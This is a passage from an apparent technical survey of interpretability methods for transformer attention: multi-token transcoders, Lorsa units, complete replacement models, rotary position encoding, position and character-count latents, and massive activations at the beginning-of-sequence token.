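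The same team added attention-output SAEs to attribution graphs built on cross-layer transcoders. The added latents showed at which layer and position attention had acted. The team found them moderately useful, but less than expected, because they often resembled latents already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. The team still sees a practical advantage in these SAEs, because each token's activation is a separate training example, whereas a dictionary with sources and destinations has to train on whole texts.

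### One behaviour, several heads

In attention superposition, several heads jointly carry out one behaviour while also contributing to others. If this is common, single heads are the wrong units for explaining attention. Researchers at Anthropic showed that it is possible by constructing a small example in which two heads carry out five behaviours.

Evidence from real models is less direct. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also copy tokens and help with acronyms, so one head can have several behaviours. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* showed that the effect drawn as a single arrow in an attribution graph can pass through many heads. Superposition requires both kinds of overlap at once, so neither observation alone establishes it.

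Jermyn and colleagues looked for it with a multi-token transcoder (MTC). An MTC receives a layer's input at every position in a text and predicts either the attention block's output or the residual stream after the whole layer. It has three components:

- An encoder, much like that of an SAE, gives latent $j$ an activation $a_j(s)$ at each source token.
- An attention step moves these activations to later positions. Each latent has its own pattern, which is a weighted sum of the original heads' patterns.
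- A decoder converts what arrives at the destination into an output.

Leaving out biases, the computation is

$$B^{(j)} = \sum_h \lambda_{jh}\,A^{(h)}, \qquad z_j(t) = \sum_{s\le t} B^{(j)}_{ts}\,a_j(s), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_j z_j(t)\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

The weights $\lambda_{jh}$ show how much latent $j$ relies on head $h$. They are the same on every text, unlike the contributions to an SAE latent. The sum also includes an artificial head that always attends to the current token, so an MTC can also imitate an MLP.

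The team trained MTCs with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer model, then trained a version in which each latent could use only one head. At equal reconstruction error, the single-head version usually had an L0 two to four times as high. Its latents were also less interpretable, because they more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. Restricting latents to one head should make the fit somewhat worse even without attention superposition, so the evidence for superposition is mainly the size of the gap and the loss of interpretability. The researchers called the result a "moderate update" toward attention superposition.

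Many of the ordinary MTC latents had clear patterns. One attended to tokens that broke a regularity, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its value changed from positive to negative at the reversal. A common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before. The team didn't know its purpose, but suggested it might detect changes between neighbouring tokens, as an edge detector does in an image.

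Someone with only a published suite could try to build cross-token features by following a residual-stream latent through a head. Jermyn and colleagues tested two versions of this. In the first, they passed each SAE latent through the head that moved it most on a given text, and found that MTC latents were slightly cleaner than the resulting features. In the second, they trained an encoder purely as an SAE and then fitted a single-head MTC decoder on top. The resulting latents were substantially harder to interpret than ordinary MTC latents. Reconstruction was slightly better when very few latents were active, and otherwise comparable or worse. They concluded that what a model moves and when it moves it are probably linked, so a dictionary should learn both together.

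Behaviours also vary widely in how much content they move. When the researchers grouped latents with similar head weights, the group sizes followed a power law. They had expected many small groups for narrow associations between two tokens and a few large ones for general copying, but found no gap between the two kinds. A dictionary whose latents each move a single direction will therefore split some behaviours into many entries.

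### Lorsa

An MTC borrows its attention patterns from the original model and so can't explain how they form. The Anthropic team's first attempt was more ambitious. They trained a very wide attention layer, with many more heads than the original, to imitate the original layer while computing its own patterns. For each head, let $W_{QK}$ be the matrix that determines its scores and $W_{OV}$ the one that determines what it copies. The most promising penalty on complexity was

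$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

A simple case shows why $\beta$ has these limits. Let all nonzero singular values be 1. Two unrelated behaviours, each with one query-key direction and one copied direction, have a total penalty of $(2\times 2)^\beta = 4^\beta$ in a shared head and $1 + 1 = 2$ in separate heads, so separating them lowers the penalty when $\beta$ is above one half. An induction head that matches on $N$ dimensions and copies $M$ dimensions has a penalty of $(NM)^\beta$, but splitting it into one head for every combination gives a total of $NM$, so keeping it whole gives a lower penalty when $\beta$ is below one. Between these limits, the penalty therefore favours separating unrelated behaviours without breaking up a single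 broad one. In practice, the team found a few interpretable heads but could not get the training to work well.

He and colleagues used a simpler constraint in Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), first published in April 2025 and later presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, here called units, each of which copies exactly one number. Unit $i$ uses the query and key matrices of a group $h$:

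$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q^h)(XW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad z^i_t = \sum_{s\le t} A^h_{ts}\,\big(w^i_V\cdot x_s\big), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{top}\,K} z^i_t\,w^i_O .$$

The vector $w^i_V$ determines what the unit reads at the source, and $w^i_O$ determines what it writes at the destination. Only the $K$ units with the largest $z^i_t$ contribute to the output at position $t$. The terms of the middle sum, called the z pattern, show how much each source contributed. A Lorsa unit is therefore a full cross-token feature, with a source, a destination and a single item of content.

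| Dictionary | Activity at the source | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | None; attribution recovers sources for one text at a time | Not modelled |
| Multi-token transcoder | Part of each latent | Fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns |
| Lorsa | Part of each unit | Computed by Lorsa's own queries and keys |

He et al. trained Lorsa on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B, with 800 million tokens of text for each. Training minimized the squared error between Lorsa's output and the real attention block's. For Pythia, which has 12 attention heads per layer, each Lorsa layer had about 6,000 units, with 64 active per token. For Llama, which has 32 heads per layer, each Lorsa layer had about 32,000 units, with 128 active per token.

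The units are less independent than these numbers make them appear. They share queries and keys in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Units in a group have identical attention patterns and differ only in what they copy, so an explanation of where one attends applies to the whole group. The researchers would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys, but performance fell sharply when they went below the original head size. It also fell when they used fewer groups than there were original heads. These results, like the high-rank features in the box prompts, suggest that many reasons for attending need more than one pair of directions.

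### What the units do

Some Lorsa units are narrower versions of known heads. In Pythia, one performs induction only for the word "you". Its attention depends mainly on query-side latents for a current word such as "thank" and key-side latents for "you" and for "the previous token was 'thank'". Two of the original heads contribute about equally to this unit. Other units continue number sequences, complete acronyms or suppress the repetition of a name, and some serve as attention sinks. The conference version by He and colleagues adds subtoken induction heads, which work on characters within tokens.

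Llama's arithmetic units are each imprecise, but several together can identify an exact number. For "36+62=", six of them carry the two numbers to the final position. Of the three for the first number, one is active when it lies between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Of the three for the second number, one requires a last digit of 2, another a value from 55 to 99, and the third a value from 38 to 63, which leaves only 62. The researchers found similar conditions in SAE latents, so in this case Lorsa mainly adds the route the information takes.

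To see whether units are spread over several of the original heads, He and colleagues estimated how much each head contributes to each unit in Pythia, and counted the heads needed to reach 90 percent. About half of the units needed one head, about a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. The paper's main text gives the share spread over several heads as about 25 percent, but this breakdown in the appendix implies about 50 percent.

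Another of their tests suggests a smaller role for superposition. They fixed Lorsa's queries and keys to those of the original heads, so that every unit had to use an existing attention pattern. The FVU was 12.4 percent, compared with 11.3 percent when Lorsa learned its queries and keys from a random start. He and colleagues fairly infer that Lorsa learns something the original patterns lack, but the original patterns alone came close. The test resembles the single-head MTC, where the penalty seemed much larger. The two results are hard to compare because the Lorsa test measures error at a fixed number of active units, while the MTC test measures the number of active latents at a fixed error.

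In automated tests, Lorsa units were about as interpretable as SAE latents. GPT-4o wrote a description of each one from examples, then used the description to predict its activity on other passages. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other fifteen. Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers. The researchers suggest that deeper units may mix more meanings, or that the automated method may handle long-range dependencies poorly. Poor handling of long-range dependencies would especially limit a test of cross-token features.

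### Where Lorsa fails

Lorsa generally reconstructs attention outputs less accurately than an SAE of the same size. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an SAE is given the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to predict that vector from the layer's input.

The SAE and Lorsa also tend to reconstruct the same layers and tokens poorly, and their error vectors at a token tend to point in similar directions. He et al. suspect a shared cause, such as very rare features or components that are not sparse. Adding Lorsa to a suite would recover information about sources and destinations, but it might not recover the content that the suite's attention SAEs miss.

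Most units in the original Lorsa layers were inactive. Wang and colleagues adapted the subspace initialisation they had used for attention SAEs. They matched each group of units to an original head, initialised it within that head's subspaces, and copied the head's queries and keys. This sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the guide to the team's software, now recommends a similar initialisation.

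The patterns can also be coarse. The guide's example for Qwen3-1.7B has 65,536 units but only 16 sets of queries and keys, so 4,096 units share each pattern. The guide suggests starting with many more sets, but allows fewer to save parameters.

### Complete replacement models

With Lorsa for the attention blocks and transcoders for the MLPs, every block in a transformer can have a sparse replacement. He and colleagues first tried this on a two-layer language model. They obtained a clear graph of induction, including the latent pairs behind the attention scores, but found little else, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. Their early attempts in the larger models failed to find Lorsa units in different layers that work together through queries and keys.

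*Bridging the Attention Gap*, listed under 12 February 2026 on the news page of OpenMOSS's software library *Llamascopium*, introduces complete replacement models (CRMs). The dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B are called Llama Scope 2. They include Lorsa dictionaries with about 16,000 units per layer, of which 64 are active per token. On 21 April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that builds attribution graphs from the Llama Scope 2 dictionaries, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

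In these graphs, Lorsa units appear as nodes beside the transcoder latents. Clicking on a unit shows the query-side and key-side latents that contribute most to its attention, singly and in pairs. This addresses a gap in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, which froze attention patterns and so did not explain them. The unit labels do not yet include this information. For example, Neuronpedia labels one last-layer unit 'say "replace"' because it promotes that word, its relatives and a Chinese equivalent. The label describes what the unit writes, but not where it attends or under what circumstances.

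"Complete" means that a suite covers every block. Neuronpedia's release page gives no figure for how often the full replacement predicts the same next token as Qwen3-1.7B, or for how much of a typical graph runs through error terms. Those figures matter because errors can build up from block to block, as Kamath and colleagues found when they added attention-output SAEs to their graphs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the residual-stream error terms from circuits made of SAE latents severely disrupts the model.

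Shabalin and Piotrowski set a useful standard for a replacement. It should explain the model's behaviour on its own, and changing it should have the same effects as changing the original model. Convincing graphs on selected prompts don't meet this standard because they rely on error terms.

### A test with checkable relations

It is hard to verify that a unit in a language model represents a particular relation between words, but in chess the rules make some relations exact. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains Lorsa layers and transcoders on Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

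One Lorsa unit links the player's own knight (the source) to the squares it can reach by a legal move (the destinations). The unit is active on those squares and attends to the knight's square. Every activation in the sample fitted this rule, and the unit was active in about 61 percent of the cases that the rule covers. For a similar bishop unit, about 99 percent of activations fitted the rule, and the unit was active in about 86 percent of the cases. Both units miss some cases, possibly because other units handle them.

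Three chess players rated how consistent the units' activity was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and the model's own MLP neurons 2.05. The players did not see which squares the Lorsa units attended to, which would probably have helped them.

Lin and colleagues then traced the model's computation in a position where a queen move gives immediate checkmate. The model assigned that move a probability of 28.8 percent, lower than the 35.8 percent it assigned to a pawn capture. Attention units carried information about a supporting bishop to the square where the mate would occur, so the model had represented a key part of the attack. The researchers suggest that it gave too much weight to keeping one of its own pawns defended.

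They describe their work as the first sparse decomposition of a full transformer, but a two-layer language model had been decomposed the year before. Their work is still the most detailed example of the combined method. The replacement layers explained more than 60 percent of the variance, though Lorsa was weaker in the middle layers. To measure the effect of a unit or latent, the researchers subtracted its output from the real model's residual stream and let the model continue. This keeps replacement errors from accumulating, but the results don't show whether the sparse layers could play chess by themselves.

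### Dictionaries that learn from sequences

An ordinary SAE's training loss is an average over separate tokens. Shuffling the recorded activations would not change the loss of any given SAE, so the objective does not reward an SAE for representing how one token's activation follows from another's. MTCs and Lorsa have to keep each text in order because their latents take input from several positions.

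Other dictionaries take the order of tokens into account without modelling attention heads. Neuronpedia hosts one, Temporal Feature Analysis by Lubana, Rager, Hindupur and colleagues, which splits an activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

Residual-stream SAEs often have latents that stay active over a long stretch of text, but their activations don't show whether the model identified the topic separately at each token or carried it over from earlier ones. Some Lorsa units in Llama 3.1 8B show what these missing links between tokens can look like. One attends from the later tokens in a sentence back to the same few words about the presidency, and He et al. found others for alcohol addiction, medication instructions and terms of service. They suggest that these units keep a topic available so that the model is more likely to use fitting vocabulary, and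 that the units are closely related to the long-lasting SAE latents. They found the units by manual inspection, and the units' function is still a hypothesis.

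## How position is encoded and used

Query-key interactions and cross-token features both connect two tokens, and the strength of the connection often depends on the distance between the tokens. The residual stream at a token also contains some information about how far into the text the token is, and models learn to keep counts, such as the number of characters since the last line break. The suites have latents for some of this information, but none for the distance between tokens as attention heads use it, because the heads apply that distance inside the attention score.

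### Distance inside the attention score

Gemma and Llama models apply distance through rotary position encoding. Each head divides its query and its key into $d_h/2$ pairs of numbers and treats every pair as a point in a plane. At position $m$, it rotates pair $l$ by the angle $m\theta_l$, using the matrix

$$R_m^{(l)} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta_l & -\sin m\theta_l\\ \sin m\theta_l & \cos m\theta_l\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_l = b^{-2l/d_h} .$$

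The base $b$ is a constant that the model's designers choose. With a base of 10,000 and a head size of 256, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, while the slowest takes about 58,000 tokens to complete a full turn.

Let $R_m$ stand for the rotation of all pairs at once. The score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ then depends on the two positions only through their difference, an identity that *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) sets out:

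$$(R_t\,q)^{\top}(R_s\,k) = q^{\top}R_{s-t}\,k .$$

*HiSA* (2026) splits the score exactly into one part per pair. Writing $\Delta = t - s$ for the distance,

$$S_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_l \lVert q^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert k^{(l)}\rVert\,\cos\!\big(\varphi^{(l)} - \Delta\,\theta_l\big),$$

where $\varphi^{(l)}$ is the angle from the query to the key in pair $l$ before any rotation. The content of the two tokens determines the lengths and $\varphi^{(l)}$, and the distance enters only through $\Delta\,\theta_l$.

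Suppose a head has a single pair that turns by 30 degrees per token. The query is $(2, 0)$ and the key is $(1, 1.73)$, which also has length 2 and lies 60 degrees from the query. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is $4\cos(60^\circ - 30^\circ\Delta)$.

| Distance in tokens | Angle between query and key after rotation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 2 |
| 2 | 0° | 4 |
| 5 | 90° | 0 |
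| 8 | 180° | −4 |

The query and key are the same in every row. If this key occurs at distances 2 and 5, and the head can attend only to those two positions, the softmax gives the nearer copy a weight of 0.98. A head can therefore attend more to one of two identical "board" tokens than to the other.

### A different query-key table for every distance

A head computes queries and keys from the residual stream, then rotates them. The rotation therefore never enters the stream, as *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes for GPT-J, an older rotary model. The values aren't rotated, so the rotation affects a head's output only by changing the attention weights. No dictionary at the suites' three sites, however wide, can have a latent for the rotation.

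An analyst who knows the positions can still apply the rotation, but the weight of a query-key interaction is then no longer one number. For latents $i$ and $j$ it becomes

$$w_{ij}(\Delta) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\,W^Q\,R_{-\Delta}\,(W^K)^{\top}\,\mathbf{d}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Two latents can raise the score when they are one token apart and lower it when they are five apart, so the list of strongest pairs changes with the distance. The tables that Liu and Deng computed without the rotation correspond to a distance of zero.

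Each rotary pair adds only a multiple of $\cos\Delta\theta_l$ and a multiple of $\sin\Delta\theta_l$, so the table can cover all distances with $d_h$ numbers per pair of latents instead of a separate entry for every distance. For 16,384 latents and a head size of 256, that is still about 69 billion numbers per head, compared with 268 million without rotation.

*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler summary by averaging a head's queries and keys over all positions and rotating one average against the other. This shows how each rotary pair's contribution changes with distance, and therefore whether the head generally prefers near or far tokens. The summary fails for queries and keys that differ greatly from their averages, and these often belong to attention sinks.

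*HiSA* suggests that much of the positional detail is unhelpful at long range. If a key is thousands of tokens away, adding one word in between rotates the fastest pair by up to a radian and can greatly change its contribution to the score, even though the relevant context is rarely tied to an exact offset. The paper proposes a form of attention that drops a pair's contribution once $\Delta\,\theta_l$ is large. A query-key table for such a model would need only the slow pairs at long distances, whereas the suites' models keep all the pairs.

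The local layers of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use sliding-window attention, so the table needs to cover only distances inside the window, while in a global layer it has to cover distances across the whole text. A large weight between two latents at a distance beyond the window can therefore matter only in a global layer. Information can still travel further than one window by passing through several local layers, but no single query-key interaction describes the whole path.

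### Absolute position in the residual stream

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so its residual stream contains absolute position from the start. Rotary models add no such vector, and position affects their attention scores only through the distance between tokens. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found that attention patterns in rotary models still vary with absolute position.

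They trace this partly to the causal mask. At position $t$ the softmax divides by a sum over $t$ sources, so the divisor depends on how much text has come before. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 0.1 at the tenth token and 0.01 at the hundredth. If the first token's value has a component that the other values lack, the size of that component in the head's output indicates the position. The other cause is the first token's path through the residual stream, which later heads use as a reference. Ruscio and colleagues found that this contribution builds up with depth in a model with sliding-window attention. If the same holds for Gemma, its local layers shorten the query-key tables but leave more positional information in the stream.

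*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures the positional part of the residual stream in rotary Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper runs each model on 32 sequences, each with a beginning-of-sequence token followed by 127 random tokens, and averages the stream at each token position midway through the network. Because the tokens are random, any systematic difference between the averages must come from position.

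### Position latents and other dense latents

Unlike the rotation, this information is available to a residual-stream SAE. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these were a by-product of training, since they are hard to interpret from the passages where they are active.

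Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction and correlated the result with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They counted a latent as a position latent if any of these rank correlations was above 0.4 in absolute value. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph occur mainly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents seem to track real paragraphs, because they hardly responded to line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting.

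The correlations concern the latents' directions, not their activations. The researchers chose this measure because a latent is zero below its threshold, even where its direction still carries information. A high correlation therefore shows that the direction encodes position, but the latent may be active over only part of the range.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from training by removing the subspace they span from the activations at layer 25 and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing an equally large set of other latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the residual stream. Most of those active on more than 30 percent of tokens come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity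 that varies in both directions along a line.

Position explains only some dense latents. In the last layer, others promote words that begin with a particular letter, and a few affect how confident the model's predictions are. In the middle layers, some pairs seem to follow whichever topics a text contrasts. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one side of such a pair, an AI judge could usually match the model's continuation to examples from the same text. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of these cases unclear, but 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. Such a latent may have no fixed meaning to record in a feature inventory. The researchers explained less than half of the dense latents they found.

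### Counting characters on a curve

A model rarely needs token position itself to make its next prediction. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or source code, it needs a count of the characters already on the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count. They took prose without line breaks and wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability.

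In a dictionary of 10 million latents that spans several layers, the researchers found ten whose average activity varied smoothly with the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges overlap, and they are wider at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten latents are active.

They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among these averages, which lie along a twisted curve. The ten latents mark points on the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents reproduce the stretches between them quite closely. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count in that subspace changed whether the model broke the line, which is good evidence that the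 model uses this representation.

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the character count with the line's width. Some attention heads do this through their query and key matrices. The query at the current token contains the count, and the key at the previous line break contains the width. The matrices rotate the curves representing these two quantities relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width and the score is highest when the line is almost full. This resembles rotary encoding, except that learned matrices rotate quantities in the residual stream. A count stored along a single straight line would not work, because its product with the width would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the boundary.

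One such head is not enough, because a single head's output was nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads with different offsets resolved the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues originally found the mechanism through query-key attributions, which showed a latent for "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" interacting with one for "35 to 50 characters so far".

The count also comes from attention. Five heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spread their attention over recent tokens. Their outputs therefore depend on how many tokens ago the line began, and a correction for token length turns this into an estimate in characters. The combined output of these five heads predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. A dictionary can represent distance once it is content in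 these outputs, though no dictionary records it in the attention scores.

A latent for the count doesn't show how the model computed it. In code that lists changes to a file, the string "@@" can mark a new starting point for counting. When "@@" was inserted into ordinary prose, the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model stopped predicting the next one at the right place. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. Count latents could reveal a wrong count in such a case, but not its cause, which is in the attention pattern.

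Gurnee and colleagues use "complexity tax" for the added complexity of describing one curve as many separate latents. Wider dictionaries had similar count latents, so the division isn't arbitrary, but some latents also split. Three of the resulting latents cover the same range of about 20 to 45 characters but are active at different line widths. A feature inventory would contain about a dozen entries for what is arguably one quantity. Finding the curve took much more manual work than finding the latents, and the researchers don't offer a general method for it.

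### Counts in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

The suites' dictionaries contain similar latents. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, it takes the layer where a linear probe best predicts the character count ($R^2$ of 0.79 in Llama and 0.87 in Gemma) and ranks that layer's latents by how much their average activity varies with the count. The top 20 have peaks spread over almost the whole line. One Llama Scope latent peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma Scope latent near 69. The automatic descriptions published for these latents often miss their role in tracking position.

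When T-Tech projected the average residual stream onto the directions of the selected latents, the curve stayed nearly the same. This is an easier test than the one in the original study, which rebuilt the curve from the latents' activations. T-Tech also used only one line width, so the characters already on the line and those remaining always added up to about the same total, and a latent could represent either. T-Tech did not test whether the models use the latents.

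In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) searched Gemma Scope for latents that track nesting depth in brackets, indentation in Python code and position in a table. For indentation and table rows, the latents mostly marked the starting value, such as an unindented line or the first row. Several latents appeared in more than one task, and Bassi and Tomar describe them as "beginning of structure" latents.

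Their results for brackets look stronger, because 15 of the top 20 latents at one layer of Gemma 2 2B peak sharply at particular depths. But the model's average activations were nearly identical for depths 2 to 10, and only depth 0 was clearly different. A probe for depth scored at least 99 percent on its training data but about 53 to 57 percent on new data, so the evidence for an exact count of depth is weak. Bassi and Tomar also suggest that rotary encoding might explain why heads in Qwen3-4B rearrange the indentation curve more than heads in Gemma 2, but Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding too.

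Such counts probably form because they help with prediction. In a small transformer trained to predict line breaks, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* finds that the curve for character counts appears at the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the curve's subspace has no effect early in training but does more and more damage as the curve takes shape.

### Does Gemma Scope 2 remove position latents?

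Gemma Scope 2's training includes a penalty on latents that are active too often. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version can eliminate all latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They also found that frequently active latents were slightly less interpretable, which is one reason to want fewer of them. Sun and colleagues object to this kind of penalty because they see these dense latents as a sign of dense information in the model.

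Sun and colleagues looked only at latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so a dictionary without such latents can't contain any position latent of the kind they describe. McDougall and colleagues don't report testing whether the dictionary also loses the positional information, so what follows is inference.

The penalty changes the dictionary but not Gemma 3's residual stream. If position varies along some direction at every token, the SAE could divide the range among many latents, each active over a small part of it, much like the character-count latents. It would need at least ten, because none may cover more than a tenth of all tokens. Each token would then have to activate one of these latents, which would take up one of only about ten places for active latents in the sparser Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. The information might instead remain in the reconstruction error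 or be spread across the activation strengths of unrelated latents. In either of these last two cases, someone searching the dictionary for position would find little, even though the model represents it.

Character-count latents are more likely to survive the penalty. If two out of ten are active at a time, each is active on about a fifth of the tokens in wrapped text. If such text makes up less than half of the training data, their overall frequency is below 10 percent on average. The latents most at risk are those that track quantities relevant almost everywhere, such as position in a sentence. A direct test would try to predict a token's position from the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, from its error, then compare the results with those from an SAE trained without the penalty. T-Tech measured line counting in Gemma 3 models but did not examine the models' dictionaries.

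### Reconstruction along the text

Position also affects how accurate the dictionaries are. Lieberum and colleagues measured squared error by token position for SAEs with 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At all three sites, the error was close to zero at the start and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. It then kept rising for attention outputs but was almost flat after 100 tokens, levelled off more gradually for the residual stream, and peaked around the tenth token for MLP outputs before declining slightly. They suggest that attention does more when there is a long text to draw on, while much of what MLPs do involves short phrases. The increase in the model's prediction loss was too noisy to measure reliably, though it also seemed slightly lower at the first few tokens.

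These measurements stop at 1,024 tokens. He et al. trained Llama Scope on texts of up to 1,024 tokens and tested it on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the average error was 12 percent higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents (L0) had risen from 50 to 55. L0 can vary because they replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training. The error had stopped rising by about 8,192 tokens.

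A 12 percent rise in error is modest for texts eight times as long. Some of the rise may be due to content rather than length, because the long documents came from a different collection than the training texts. The average error also doesn't show which information the dictionary lost, and a latent for a rare long-range relation could fail without noticeably changing the average. He et al. expect that a little more training on long texts would help, but they had not tried it. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall et al. report error and L0 only on texts of 1,024 tokens.

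## The beginning-of-sequence token

Most language models process a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. In many layers its activation is far larger than an ordinary token's, and many attention heads give it most of their attention. The training data for the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries nevertheless excludes this token, so no dictionary in either suite has learned from it.

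### What each suite excludes

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues collected no activations from BOS, end-of-sequence or padding tokens, and they masked these tokens when computing metrics. They also trained a few dictionaries on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using the same documents wrapped in the model's chat format. For these dictionaries, they also skipped the user prefix, the tokens that open the user's turn, because its activations had much larger norms and were the same in every document. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues put a BOS token before each document but dropped the activations at the BOS and end-of-sequence tokens.

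The practice is less certain for Gemma Scope 2, but McDougall and colleagues very probably excluded BOS from training there too. They mention masking special tokens only for their metrics, and their model card for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B dictionaries doesn't mention special tokens. However, they write that they largely kept the first suite's training method and discuss only the differences in detail, and they list no difference on this point. It is harder to infer whether they also skipped the user prefix, because they trained the chat dictionaries on real conversations, not wrapped documents.

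### Why one token could dominate training

Suppose that a text has 1,024 tokens, that 1,023 of them have activations of length 1, and that the BOS activation has length 100. An SAE's training loss uses squared lengths, so BOS contributes 10,000 and all the other tokens together contribute 1,023. One token then supplies

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1{,}023} \approx 0.91$$

of the total. At the start of training, the SAE would reduce its loss mostly by learning to rebuild BOS.

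It could probably learn this quickly, because the BOS activation never changes, but two other problems would remain. Both Gemma suites divide all activations at a site by one number, so that their average squared length is 1. If BOS counted toward that average, the squared lengths of ordinary tokens would be about 11 times smaller. The sparsity penalty would then be about 11 times stronger relative to their reconstruction error.

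The other problem is that BOS dominates the FVU, so a user can't judge from it how well a dictionary works on text. A dictionary that reconstructed BOS perfectly but missed 20 percent of the variance of every other token would have an FVU of about 2 percent, while one that missed only BOS would have an FVU of about 91 percent.

*The curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2. In GPT-2 Small, one entry of the BOS activation reaches about 3,000, while activations at later positions are typically about 100 times smaller.

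### How the first token gets so large

Researchers call these extreme entries massive activations. They occur in only a few dimensions of the residual stream and at only a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of their origin, based mainly on Llama and Qwen models.

The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1 and each attention block applies a fixed linear map to its normalised activation. In the early layers, these maps turn the activation toward a particular direction $s$.

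An early MLP then amplifies whatever points along $s$. If $h$ is the MLP's normalised input, its output in an affected entry $k$ is roughly

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a constant set by the weights and is very large for a few entries. Doubling the input along $s$ quadruples the output. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers. Later blocks add amounts that are typically hundreds of times smaller, so the large values persist in the residual stream until an MLP near the end of the model cancels them.

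The massive activations come from the first position, not from the BOS token's identity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary token first in turn. In every model they tested, more than 98 percent of the tokens developed massive activations, and in Llama 3 8B the share was 99.8 percent.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. The formula above assumes that the MLP's activation function leaves its input nearly unchanged for these tokens. They found this approximately true in only one of six models, Llama 2 7B. In their version, a single entry of the MLP's input triggers the effect, and the output grows with the square of that entry. For the first token in one example from Llama 3.2 1B, entry 894 was 8.8 and every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed random vectors to this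 MLP, the output had massive activations if the largest number was in entry 894, but not if it was in either of two other entries they tried.

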